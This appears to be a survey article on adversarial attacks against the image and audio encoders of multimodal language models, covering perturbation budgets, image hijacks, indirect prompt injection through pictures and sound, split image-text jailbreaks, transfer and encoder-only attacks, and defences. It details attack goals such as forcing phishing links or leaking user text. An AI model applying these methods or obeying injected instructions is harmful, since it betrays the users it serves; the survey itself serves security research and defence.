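# Security of image and audio encoders in multimodal AI models, and defences against injected instructions

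## How images and sound reach a language model

A multimodal AI model is a language model that takes in images or sound as well as text. Chatbots that describe photographs, voice assistants that respond to speech without transcribing it, and software agents that work from screenshots all depend on such models. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so most designs add a second network, called the encoder, that first turns the picture or recording into vectors. An attacker who controls only an image on a web page, or a clip played in an online meeting, can sometimes change what the model writes and, if the model operates software, what it does there. Filters that check text for suspicious requests miss the attack when the image or recording contains no readable words. Researchers began to demonstrate such attacks on open models in 2023, and most defences are newer.

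### From pixels to image tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, an open model in which this connection is very simple.

In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) describe how software pads an uploaded photograph and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Attackers can exploit this step on its own. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the resized picture has 338,688 values in total.

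LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to produce similar vectors for a picture and a fitting description. The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of 576 patches, 24 across and 24 down, each with 14 by 14 pixels and 588 values. It multiplies the values of each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then passes all the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, in which every vector takes up information from the others. The vector for a patch of sky therefore depends partly on the beach below it, and changing a few pixels in one corner can shift vectors all over the grid.

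The encoder produces vectors of 1,024 numbers each, whereas the word vectors in the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 have 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). A small network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors to the larger size. The first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector, which Liu and colleagues later replaced with a two-layer network.

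| Stage | Shape | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|
| Resized photograph | 336 × 336 pixels × 3 colours | 338,688 |
| Patches | 576 × 588 | 338,688 |
| Encoder output | 576 × 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Image tokens, after the projector | 576 × 5,120 | 2,949,120 |

Meanwhile the user's question goes through a tokeniser, which splits it into text tokens (words and pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the joining of the two streams in symbols. If v₁ to v₅₇₆ are the encoder's outputs and e₁ to eₙ the text vectors, the language model receives

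x = [p₁, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, eₙ], where pᵢ = proj(vᵢ).

A short question adds a dozen or so text tokens, so image tokens can fill most of the sequence. The language model then applies the same operations to image and text tokens. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the hidden state, and the hidden states of the text draw on those of the image. Some models mark where the image tokens begin and end, but these markers do not stop the model from acting on the picture's contents. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

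Newer models vary the sizes. InternVL3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patches and ends with 256 image tokens. Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token then represents 9,408 colour values, compared with 588 for a single patch. A few models have no separate encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes "native" models, including Fuyu and EVE, that feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Pixels still enter these models as continuous vectors, so attackers can still target them through images, but defences that retrain a separate encoder don't apply.

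### Three schemes for sound

A digital recording is also a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at an instant. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 of them per second. In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser transcribed the recording, a language model wrote an answer from the transcript alone, and a synthesiser read the answer aloud. Developers could place a text filter between these steps. But the process was slow and lost any information the transcript left out, so recent audio-language models process the sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these models into three schemes.

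Most of the cited models process audio as projected continuous features, the same method used for images. An encoder computes acoustic features from the waveform, an adapter (equivalent to the projector used for images) maps them into the space of the word vectors, and the language model receives the result alongside the text.

Other models use discrete audio tokens. They also start from acoustic features, but they compare each feature vector with a fixed list of reference vectors and keep only the number of the closest one. The developers add these numbers to the language model's vocabulary as new tokens. A hybrid scheme uses both discrete tokens, for efficiency, and continuous features, for acoustic detail.

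When the closest entry is picked, a tiny change to the sound either leaves the choice as it was or switches it to another entry, so the usual calculation of how the output depends on the input cannot continue through this step. This did not protect the models that Chen and colleagues tested. They estimated the missing part of the calculation and hijacked all 13 models, whose designs varied widely.

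Sound poses a further difficulty that images mostly do not. In a voice conversation, the user's request arrives as audio, so the model must treat some sounds as instructions, but it may also receive recordings to analyse through the same input.

### Why pixels give an attacker more room than words

Small computed changes to inputs fooled neural networks long before language models had image or audio encoders. According to NIST, two research groups independently showed in 2013 that an attacker could calculate a change to an input that made a classifier assign the wrong label. In a picture, a person would often hardly notice the change. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner later did the same to speech recognition, producing waveforms that sounded almost like the original but were transcribed as any text they chose. An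 attacker can do more with this technique against a language model, which writes open-ended text and may call tools, than against a classifier, which can only pick a wrong label.

Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any single colour value. A budget of 16/255 means 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Some studies use much less: Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, worked with 2/255 and 4/255. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, express the attacker's problem as a constrained search. Given an image y, a user prompt x and a target text t, find the altered image y′ that maximises

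P(t | x, y′) subject to ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget and the bars measure the size of the change, most often as the largest change to any one value.

Even a tight budget for changing pixels leaves an attacker a great deal of freedom. A text token is one choice from a finite vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In a 14-pixel patch with a budget of 16/255, each of the 588 values can take up to 33 settings, so the number of possible versions of the patch has almost 900 digits. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) considers an attacker who can set a token's vector freely, and finds that the space of possible vectors is vastly larger than the vocabulary. An attacker who controls only an image has less freedom than that, because the encoder limits which vectors the pixels can produce.

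An attacker can exploit the large number of colour values in an image because gradients remove the need to search blindly. Apart from the rounding of pixel values, every step from colour value to output probability is a smooth calculation. Software can therefore work backwards through the steps and calculate, for all 338,688 values at once, which direction of change makes the target text more likely and by how much. Gradients are harder to use with text because they point towards a vector that usually doesn't match any word, so the attacker has to choose a nearby word and test whether it still works.

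Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how much this hampered text attacks. They used two search methods that could alter up to 30 tokens to try to make chat models produce a short toxic phrase. The better method succeeded in 67 to 84 per cent of attempts on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, depending on where in the prompt the altered tokens stood. On Vicuna, which had such training, it succeeded in 6 to 8 per cent. These low figures reflected poor search at least as much as the model's safety, because the search methods also failed in cases where brute force had shown that a working text existed.

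*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compared the two kinds of attack using the same objective. The text attack could use any 32 tokens and 12 times the computation, but it still did worse than image changes within 16/255. The paper cautions that no theorem proves image attacks must be easier, and that better search over words may narrow the gap. Both studies date from 2023 and used the text attacks of that year. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) still draws the underlying contrast, but notes that some text attacks now borrow continuous methods.

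A text filter needs characters, but an image token is a vector that need not match any word. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the vocabulary entries nearest to selected image tokens at the input had nothing to do with the image patch, and some were fragments of computer code such as "_status". How often this happens depends on the language model. Krojer and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to judge the matches, found that comparison with the vocabulary gave a sensible description for 34 to 62 per cent of image tokens in models built on OLMo, but for fewer than 20 per cent in models built on Qwen2.

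Krojer and colleagues found that most image tokens can nevertheless be interpreted by comparing their hidden states with those of words in full sentences, taken from about three million captions. With this method, 68 per cent of image tokens were interpretable, averaged over 15 models and all layers, compared with 32 and 24 per cent for the two older methods. The images were ordinary photographs, not attacks, so the figures do not show that an injected instruction would be as easy to interpret. They are still a reason to look for injected instructions in the hidden states, which text filters do not check.

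### Attackers and how researchers measure success

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the answers, like any customer of a commercial service. A transfer attack falls between the two: the attacker computes a perturbation on a model whose weights are public and tries it on another model. Transfer is more plausible when the two models share components. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, have different language models but use the same CLIP encoder with its weights frozen.

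People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, has complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into material that the model was only meant to process, and the user is the victim. A doctored photograph that gets an assistant to forward the user's email is an injection, even though forwarding email is permitted. Chen and colleagues, however, count jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and call the third-party case "indirect". The distinction also affects how difficult the attack is, because a jailbreaker controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack, while a third party cannot know what the user will ask and must make the image or sound seem normal.

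Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends on the goal and on how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues required an exact match with the target text for one family of attacks and used a language model to judge success for another, so a rate of 80 per cent can mean different things even within one paper.

The most important measure of a defence is how often adaptive attacks succeed against it, meaning attacks designed by someone who knows the defence. Results from image classifiers are discouraging. NIST cites one team that circumvented 13 published defences in this way, and an earlier study in which researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples.

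### Four places for a defence

A defender can clean an image or recording before it reaches the encoder, which requires no change to the model. *CoDefend* (2025) does this as part of its defence, using a network that tries to remove perturbations from the image.

Developers can also defend the encoder itself. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP, without changing the projector or language model, so that a slightly altered image yields nearly the same vectors as the original. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this approach only works against attacks that distort perception. If an image contains a legible order, a good encoder will transmit it accurately, and the fault lies in the language model treating it as an instruction.

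After the encoder processes an image or sound, the language model computes hidden states, which a defender can inspect or alter while the model runs. HiddenDetect, which *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) classes as an intervention during inference, measures how closely these states resemble the pattern that accompanies a refusal. Other defences train probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of an injected instruction. Zhang and colleagues blank out the few image tokens that most influence the answer.

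The last place for a defence is the set of actions the model can take. NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled output can do little harm. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also lists restricted privileges and output checks among its remedies. Restricting privileges does not depend on recognising the attack. An assistant without permission to send email cannot forward the user's inbox, whatever an image contains, but it also cannot send emails for the user.

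## Altered images that make open models write an attacker's text

Between June and September 2023, four research groups published attacks that altered an image to control part of what a model wrote. All four used gradients to calculate the alteration and worked with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The groups wanted the models to write different things and defined success differently, which matters when comparing their figures.

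### The demonstrations of 2023

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT, an open model that accepts sound as well as images. In their scenario, the victim receives a picture or clip by email, or finds it on a web page, and asks a chatbot about it. Even a chatbot with no internet connection is exposed, because the user gives it the file.

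The attacks had two goals. The first was to make the model answer with a text the attacker chose. PandaGPT, for example, replied with a phishing message when asked to describe a sound. The second was to make the model's first answer contain an instruction, which the model then followed in later turns because a chatbot processes the whole conversation before each reply. LLaVA talked like a pirate after one such picture, and PandaGPT kept mentioning Italy after one such recording. The second attack was easy to notice because the user could see the instruction in the first answer. The paper gives only examples and no success rate, and the researchers put no limit on the size of the changes. They had also tried the obvious method of writing the instruction on the picture or speaking it in the recording, but this had no effect on either model.

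Carlini and colleagues altered images to make open models produce a chosen toxic phrase. They counted an attempt as successful if the toxic word appeared anywhere in the answer. Every attempt succeeded on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, whereas the text attacks in the same paper mostly failed on a safety-trained model. The starting images were random coloured noise, so the experiment did not show that an ordinary-looking picture could control a model in this way. By the paper's averages, attacking LLaVA took between about a fifth and a third as much change to the image as attacking the other models, although the paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable.

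*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* describes a broader effect. The researchers altered a photograph of a panda to make a few dozen insulting sentences more likely, then showed it to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests, many of them on other subjects, and read ten answers to each. With a change of at most 16/255, compliance rose from 50 to 80 per cent for requests about violence and crime, from 26 to 62 per cent for attacks on social groups, and from 49 to 59 per cent for disinformation. MiniGPT-4 refused rather little to begin with, but the picture weakened its refusals in general rather than only making it repeat the insults.

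Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, made the most careful measurements of the four. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on a safety-trained language model, with four goals:

- to write one fixed sentence that sends the user to a malicious website;
- to repeat the user's text inside a command that would email it to the attacker;
- to comply with harmful requests;
- to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

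The researchers tested the fixed sentence on 1,000 user instructions that they had not used to compute the image, and counted a success only when the output matched character for character. The email command had to be valid and contain what the user had typed. They graded the other two goals by hand. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Largest change to a colour value | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Harmful request | False belief |
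|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |

The fixed sentence never appeared at a limit of 2/255 but almost always appeared at 4/255, a change of four brightness steps out of 255, which is very hard to see in a photograph. The false belief was much harder to produce, because the model had to apply it to questions that did not mention Rome. When the attack succeeded, the model answered that the river beside the Eiffel Tower was the Tiber. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80 per cent for all four goals and describes the changes as small, but the false belief passed 80 per cent only when the researchers put no limit on the change. At 16/255 it appeared in two of 20 test answers.

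Bailey and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls only part of what the model sees, such as one picture on a web page that an assistant views as a screenshot. A square covering 7 per cent of the image achieved a 95 per cent success rate with the fixed sentence if it was always in the same place. When its position varied, the square had to cover about half the image.

### Answers that still describe the picture

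An attack that makes the model write a fixed sentence is easy to notice, because a user who asks about a share-price chart and gets an unrelated advertisement will suspect that something is wrong. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024; USENIX Security 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues required the answer both to respond properly to the user's question about the picture and to have some property chosen by the attacker. In one of their examples, LLaVA discusses the same share-price chart in hopeful or gloomy terms, or adds a link, depending on which hidden change the chart contains.

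The researchers tested twelve properties: a positive, negative or neutral tone; formal or informal style; English, French or Spanish; a Republican or Democratic slant; promotion of an investment scheme; and a link chosen by the attacker. Since the attacker cannot know the user's question, they computed each image using many plausible questions, each paired with an answer that described the picture accurately but had the desired property. They then tested the image on other questions. The earlier attacks aimed to produce fixed texts unrelated to the picture, so the answers looked out of place.

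Zhang and colleagues compare such an image to a soft prompt. To make a soft prompt, engineers put extra vectors in front of the user's text and adjust them with gradients until the model behaves as they want, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Engineers use this technique because it takes less computation than retraining the model. An attacker normally cannot use it, because a chatbot accepts text and not vectors. However, an image lets the attacker adjust vectors indirectly, because changing its pixels also changes the image tokens.

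If the comparison is right, an altered image should sometimes achieve what no written instruction does. To test this, the researchers gave the models an unaltered image with a written instruction to the same effect. A real attacker could not add that instruction. Each cell in the table below shows the percentage of answers with the property, first for the written instruction and then for the altered image.

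| Property of the answer | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the investment scheme | 36 → 51 | 9 → 33 | 1 → 49 |
| Contains the attacker's link | 11 → 22 | 9 → 25 | 1 → 31 |
| Is in Spanish | 79 → 80 | 1 → 21 | 1 → 37 |
| Has a Republican slant | 22 → 45 | 27 → 18 | 13 → 27 |
| Has a positive tone | 61 → 44 | 68 → 41 | 36 → 43 |

Without any instruction, the first four properties never occurred, and between 11 and 18 per cent of answers were positive. LLaVA hardly ever answered in Spanish when asked to in writing, but did so for a fifth of questions about the altered images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities that the underlying language model still had, and that the images recovered them. The result also reflects how badly these early models followed instructions, which made the written instruction a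 weak baseline.

The effect was uneven. Some of the twelve properties hardly test the attack, since the models wrote formal English anyway. On LLaVA, the share of answers with a negative tone rose only from 3 to 5 per cent. Still, an attacker who spreads a picture widely may be satisfied if a quarter of the answers include a link, particularly if the rest of each answer gives the reader no reason for doubt.

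The evidence for that last point is good. ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated about 96 per cent of the answers relevant to the question and the original picture. It rated none relevant for images made with the method of *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, although the permitted change was the same size. Keeping the pixel change small is therefore not enough to preserve the picture's meaning for the model. The researchers also compared the encoder's vectors for pairs of pictures, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. In MiniGPT-4, an altered image scored 0.58 against its original, compared with 0.69 for harmless edits such as blurring or flipping and 0.54 for unrelated pictures. By this measure the altered image was almost as different from its original as an unrelated picture, yet the model still described it correctly.

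These figures come from 15 pictures and a budget of 32/255, twice the limit in many studies. At 16/255, MiniGPT-4's share of positive answers fell from 44 to 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for unaltered pictures. JPEG compression of the 32/255 images reduced the share from 44 to 23 per cent. When the attack used a visible patch instead, the share after compression was 52 per cent.

### One aim behind many goals

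The attacks on fixed texts and on slanted answers share the constrained search introduced earlier: within a budget ε of the original image y, the attacker looks for the altered image y′ that makes the target text t most likely after the user's question x. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is a product with one factor for each of its n tokens:

The probability that a model writes the attacker's text t, given a prompt x and an altered image y′, is the product of the probabilities of each token given the prompt, the image and the preceding tokens: P(t | x, y′) = P(t₁ | x, y′) × P(t₂ | x, y′, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, y′, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁). The altered image must stay within a distance ε of the original image y, so ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ ε.

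An exact text is hard to produce because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. If each of 20 tokens had a probability of 95 per cent, a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would write the whole text only 36 per cent of the time. A slanted answer is easier to produce because many different texts will do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, report from experiments and a theoretical argument that changes to an image too small to notice can determine each token a model writes. The exact-match results of Bailey and colleagues support this for one fixed sentence on one model whose weights the attacker had. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker with this control can carry out most other attacks by choosing the right target text. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack covers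 jailbreaks, hijacking (the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's), false descriptions of the image, breaches of privacy, denial of service, and "sponge" images that waste computing time. An image's owner can also use the technique to add a hidden watermark to protect copyright.

### Changed answers and delivered targets

Several papers on "universal" images, which are meant to work whatever the user asks, report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent or more. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, object that such figures don't distinguish influence, where the image changes the answer, from precise injection, where the attacker's chosen content appears in the answer. If an attacker wants the answer to include a link, an image that makes the model describe a dog as a collage of text fragments achieves influence but not precise injection.

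To measure the two separately, Liu and Lao combined two published methods. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which computes an abstract-looking image meant to make a model write a target phrase. The second, a ready-made network called AnyAttack, converts that image into a faint pattern that an attacker can add to any photograph, here within 16/255. Liu and Lao chose seven target phrases, including a web address, a false claim about an election and a request for a card number. They added the resulting patterns to seven pictures, three photographs and four screenshots or scanned documents, and asked four small open models 15 ordinary questions about each picture. They did this with abstract images computed on two, three and four of the models, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer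 for the clean picture and one for the altered picture.

A simple comparison of wording found that 66.4 per cent of the answers had changed. A language model acting as judge found that 46.6 per cent had changed substantially. The same judge found content related to the attacker's target in only 50 of the 6,615 pairs (0.756 per cent), including faint traces such as the word "PRESIDENT" for the election claim. The exact target appeared twice (0.030 per cent). In the case that Liu and Lao describe in detail, the model was asked for all the text in a screenshot of program code. It described a web browser instead and wrote out the attacker's address.

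The average includes BLIP-2, one of the four models, which supplied a third of the pairs and never changed its answer. For the other three models, the altered picture changed about 99.5 per cent of answers, and some target content appeared in 1.1 per cent. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may have resisted because its connecting network, the Q-Former, compresses the whole image into 32 vectors. The 2023 results count against this as a general explanation, since MiniGPT-4 also uses a Q-Former and Carlini and colleagues attacked it successfully every time. Liu and Lao list other possible causes, including the reduction in image size before BLIP-2 processes the picture, but they did not run the experiment that would separate them.

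They also give a reason for their low injection figure. AnyAttack learned to produce patterns that imitate the general content of a picture, not exact wording, so the second step erases much of what the first put in. For instance, a target about a card number produced text about account numbers. They did not measure how often the first image delivers its phrase without the second step. The 0.030 per cent figure therefore describes this combination of methods and is not a corrected success rate for earlier attacks.

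The objection does affect how the earlier rates should be read. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match, so it does not affect their rates of 94 to 100 per cent. Rahmatullaev and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a safety classifier, given only the answer, judged it unsafe. Their strongest images raised the share of unsafe answers from between 2 and 19 per cent to between 65 and 93 per cent, depending on the model. That is more than a changed answer, and it is the result that matters to a jailbreaker, but it does not show whether a third party could place a particular link or sentence in a stranger's conversation. Rates of 60 to 80 per cent from studies of this kind are evidence about jailbreaks, and they cannot be applied to prompt injection without a separate count of how often the target text appeared.

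### The need for the model's weights

Nearly all the high figures come from attacks in which the attacker had the target model's weights. These are easy to get for open models, and Bailey and colleagues point out that many products run on such models. Zhang and colleagues needed only one to three and a half hours on one or two graphics cards to make an image. Attacks that use only the encoder, which different models often share, require even less access.

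The attacks worked much less well on models whose weights were not used to make the images. Bailey and colleagues made images that forced a model to write a fixed sentence, but those made for LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, or vice versa. An image they computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded in 99.8 per cent of cases on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. Images that weakened refusals in general transferred better than those that forced an exact sentence. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, images made for other models raised LLaVA's share of toxic answers from 9 per cent to between 18 and 21 per cent, while an image made for LLaVA itself raised it to 52 per cent.

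The attacks failed on commercial models in the few tests that these groups ran. Zhang and colleagues' images had some effect on other open models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave positive answers slightly less often than with clean pictures (23 against 28 per cent) and negative answers about as often (6 against 5 per cent). Liu and Lao tried their best image on GPT-4o once. Its reply mentioned the distortion, transcribed the code correctly and did not mention the attacker's address.

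In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used open models to compute the images. They report that models the attacker had no access to carried out the attacker's task in 66.36 per cent of cases, on average 49 percentage points more than with four earlier methods. The attack targets hidden states in the middle layers, where the model combines the picture with the question, rather than only the image tokens or the final answer. Their attacker knows the user's exact question in advance, which is a reasonable assumption for software that sends the same question with every picture, but much less so for a person chatting with an assistant.

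## Attacks on the image encoder alone

An attacker may need only the image encoder to compute an altered image that misleads a vision-language model. The language model receives only image tokens, not pixels, so it cannot tell an altered photograph of a tank from a photograph of an ambulance if the encoder produces the same vectors for both.

Encoders are easy to obtain because developers reuse them. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, report that builders of open models at the time usually took a pretrained encoder such as CLIP and kept its weights fixed while training the rest. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, list the same version of CLIP in LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-Adapter V2, and a larger relative, EVA-CLIP, in both MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. The survey *Adversarial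 Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* calls access to only part of a system "grey-box" and notes that multimodal systems often combine open and proprietary components. A company that keeps its language model secret may still have built on a public encoder, although an attacker would have to find out or guess which one.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a projector consisting of a single matrix that loses no information cannot cancel the attacker's change to the encoder's output. If the output moves by an amount Δ, the image tokens move by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any vector. The proof applies to the first LLaVA but not to LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer projector. The evidence that the change survives LLaVA-1.5's projector is experimental.

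A change in the image tokens can affect the answer in several ways, which papers often group together as "success". The answer may simply get worse, becoming wrong or unrelated to the picture. The model may give a false description that the attacker chose, such as calling a tank an ambulance. Or it may write an exact text that the attacker chose, such as a web address.

### Worse answers

Mei and colleagues aimed only to make answers worse. Their attack, VEAttack, alters a picture so that the encoder's output no longer resembles its output for the original. They tested it on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, with 500 pictures per task and changes of at most 4/255. The table gives averages over the three models. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written descriptions and can exceed 100.

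| Task | Clean pictures | Altered pictures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | 71.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| Questions about text in the picture (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Is a named object present? (POPE) | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

The captions became almost worthless. The paper's summary reports a fall of 75.7 per cent for question answering, but that figure covers only questions about text. Accuracy on general questions fell by less than half. Mei and colleagues found that the models relied more on the user's words when answering questions than when writing captions, and many questions can be answered by a sensible guess without looking at the picture. The last row understates the damage because guessing also raises the scores there. Random yes-or-no answers score about 50 on a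 balanced test, so a score of 49 means that the models had more or less stopped using the picture.

The same group later reported a stronger version, *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Earlier attacks on the encoder tended to spoil a few features of a picture and leave others intact, so the model could still answer questions about the rest. *PA-Attack* spread the damage more widely and raised the average fall in performance over the five tasks from about 68 to 75 per cent, with the same limit on pixel changes.

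These models were old by 2026. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four more recent open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. They altered 1,000 photographs and asked each model to describe them in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether each description differed in meaning from the description of the original photograph. In a separate test, they paired each photograph with a random other one and tried to make the model describe that one instead. The table gives success rates in per cent. The smaller limit on the alterations is about 13/255 and the larger is 51/255.

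| Model | Description changed (13/255) | Attacker's description (13/255) | Attacker's description (51/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.7 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM | 99.8 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The figures in the first column are probably a little too high. A model may describe the same photograph differently on two occasions, and the paper does not report how often the judge found a difference when the picture was unaltered. Still, this variation could hardly explain rates between 93 and 99.8 per cent.

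### False descriptions

Making a model describe a picture chosen by the attacker was much harder, and success varied by model. Phi-3.5-Vision gave the attacker's description in about 2 per cent of cases, although the same kind of attack changed the model's description 93 per cent of the time. Zini and colleagues do not explain why Phi-3.5-Vision differs from the others. They point out that pairing images at random made the task difficult, since the attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. An attacker who can choose a convenient pair might do better. However, they describe the changes as imperceptible, which is doubtful at 51 of 255 brightness steps.

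A false description can also serve as a jailbreak. Shayegani and colleagues showed this in 2023 by dividing a forbidden request between the text and the image. The written question was vague and harmless. The picture also looked harmless, but its vectors resembled those of a picture of the forbidden subject. The language model took the subject from the image tokens and answered the question about it. Safety training had taught models to refuse such requests in writing, so it did not stop a request whose subject came from the image.

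The researchers tested eight kinds of prohibited content on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 with 6,400 queries, and three people judged the answers. The most effective pictures succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts on LLaVA and 63 per cent on LLaMA-Adapter V2. When the researchers instead matched a picture to CLIP's vector for a written description of the same subject, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its vector space, and the researchers suspect that a picture pushed towards the text region is unlike anything the language model has learned to interpret.

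Neither model was a demanding test of safety training. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' overview, LLaMA-Adapter V2 had none. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate on that model to its poor image understanding, so a model with better vision could be more exposed.

The same method works against an unsuspecting user. In another experiment, the user asked for a cover letter, a message about groceries or an email requesting a day off while a doctored picture was in the conversation. LLaVA did what the user asked but worked the attacker's subject into the text, in its own words, in 75 to 81 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of picture imitated. LLaMA-Adapter V2 did so in 36 to 42 per cent.

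### Exact text

None of these studies showed that an attack on the encoder alone can make a model write, word for word, a sentence chosen by the attacker. The closest attempt was by Shayegani and colleagues, who made harmless-looking pictures whose vectors resembled those of a picture of a written instruction. The user then asked the model to read the text in the image. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model recognised the instruction and obeyed it.

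At its normal level of randomness, LLaVA wrote without stopping in 21 per cent of attempts, spoke like a pirate in 12 per cent, and never revealed its initial prompt. With randomness turned almost off, the rates rose to 79, 62 and 3 per cent. LLaMA-Adapter V2 followed no instruction in more than 12 per cent of attempts. Most of these instructions asked for a way of behaving, which many different responses would satisfy. The attack also needed the user to ask the model to read the text.

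Shayegani and colleagues give two reasons for the low rates. CLIP learned mostly from pictures of objects, so its vectors represent a bicycle or a knife better than a verb such as "say". The models had also learned to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them. When shown the instruction in plain letters, they often read it correctly but did not act on it. Newer models follow written instructions more readily, which may have weakened this second obstacle.

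An attacker who computes only on the encoder can choose what the picture appears to show, but not the exact wording of the model's output. The probability of each output token comes from the language model, and the attacker has no gradient from those probabilities. Bailey and colleagues achieved exact matches to a target text, but they had the weights of the whole model.

### Cost and access

An attacker who only wants a worse answer or a false description needs much less time and memory to attack the encoder alone than to attack the whole model. According to Zini and colleagues, the encoder holds between 1.6 per cent (FastVLM) and 18 per cent (Qwen2.5-VL) of the parameters in the models they tested, and only 0.9 per cent in a version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters. Their encoder attack on Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds per picture, while an attack through the whole model ran for more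 than 20 minutes without success. Attacking only the encoder also cut memory use from roughly 36 gigabytes to 12, which many graphics cards for home computers have. In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per picture on much weaker hardware.

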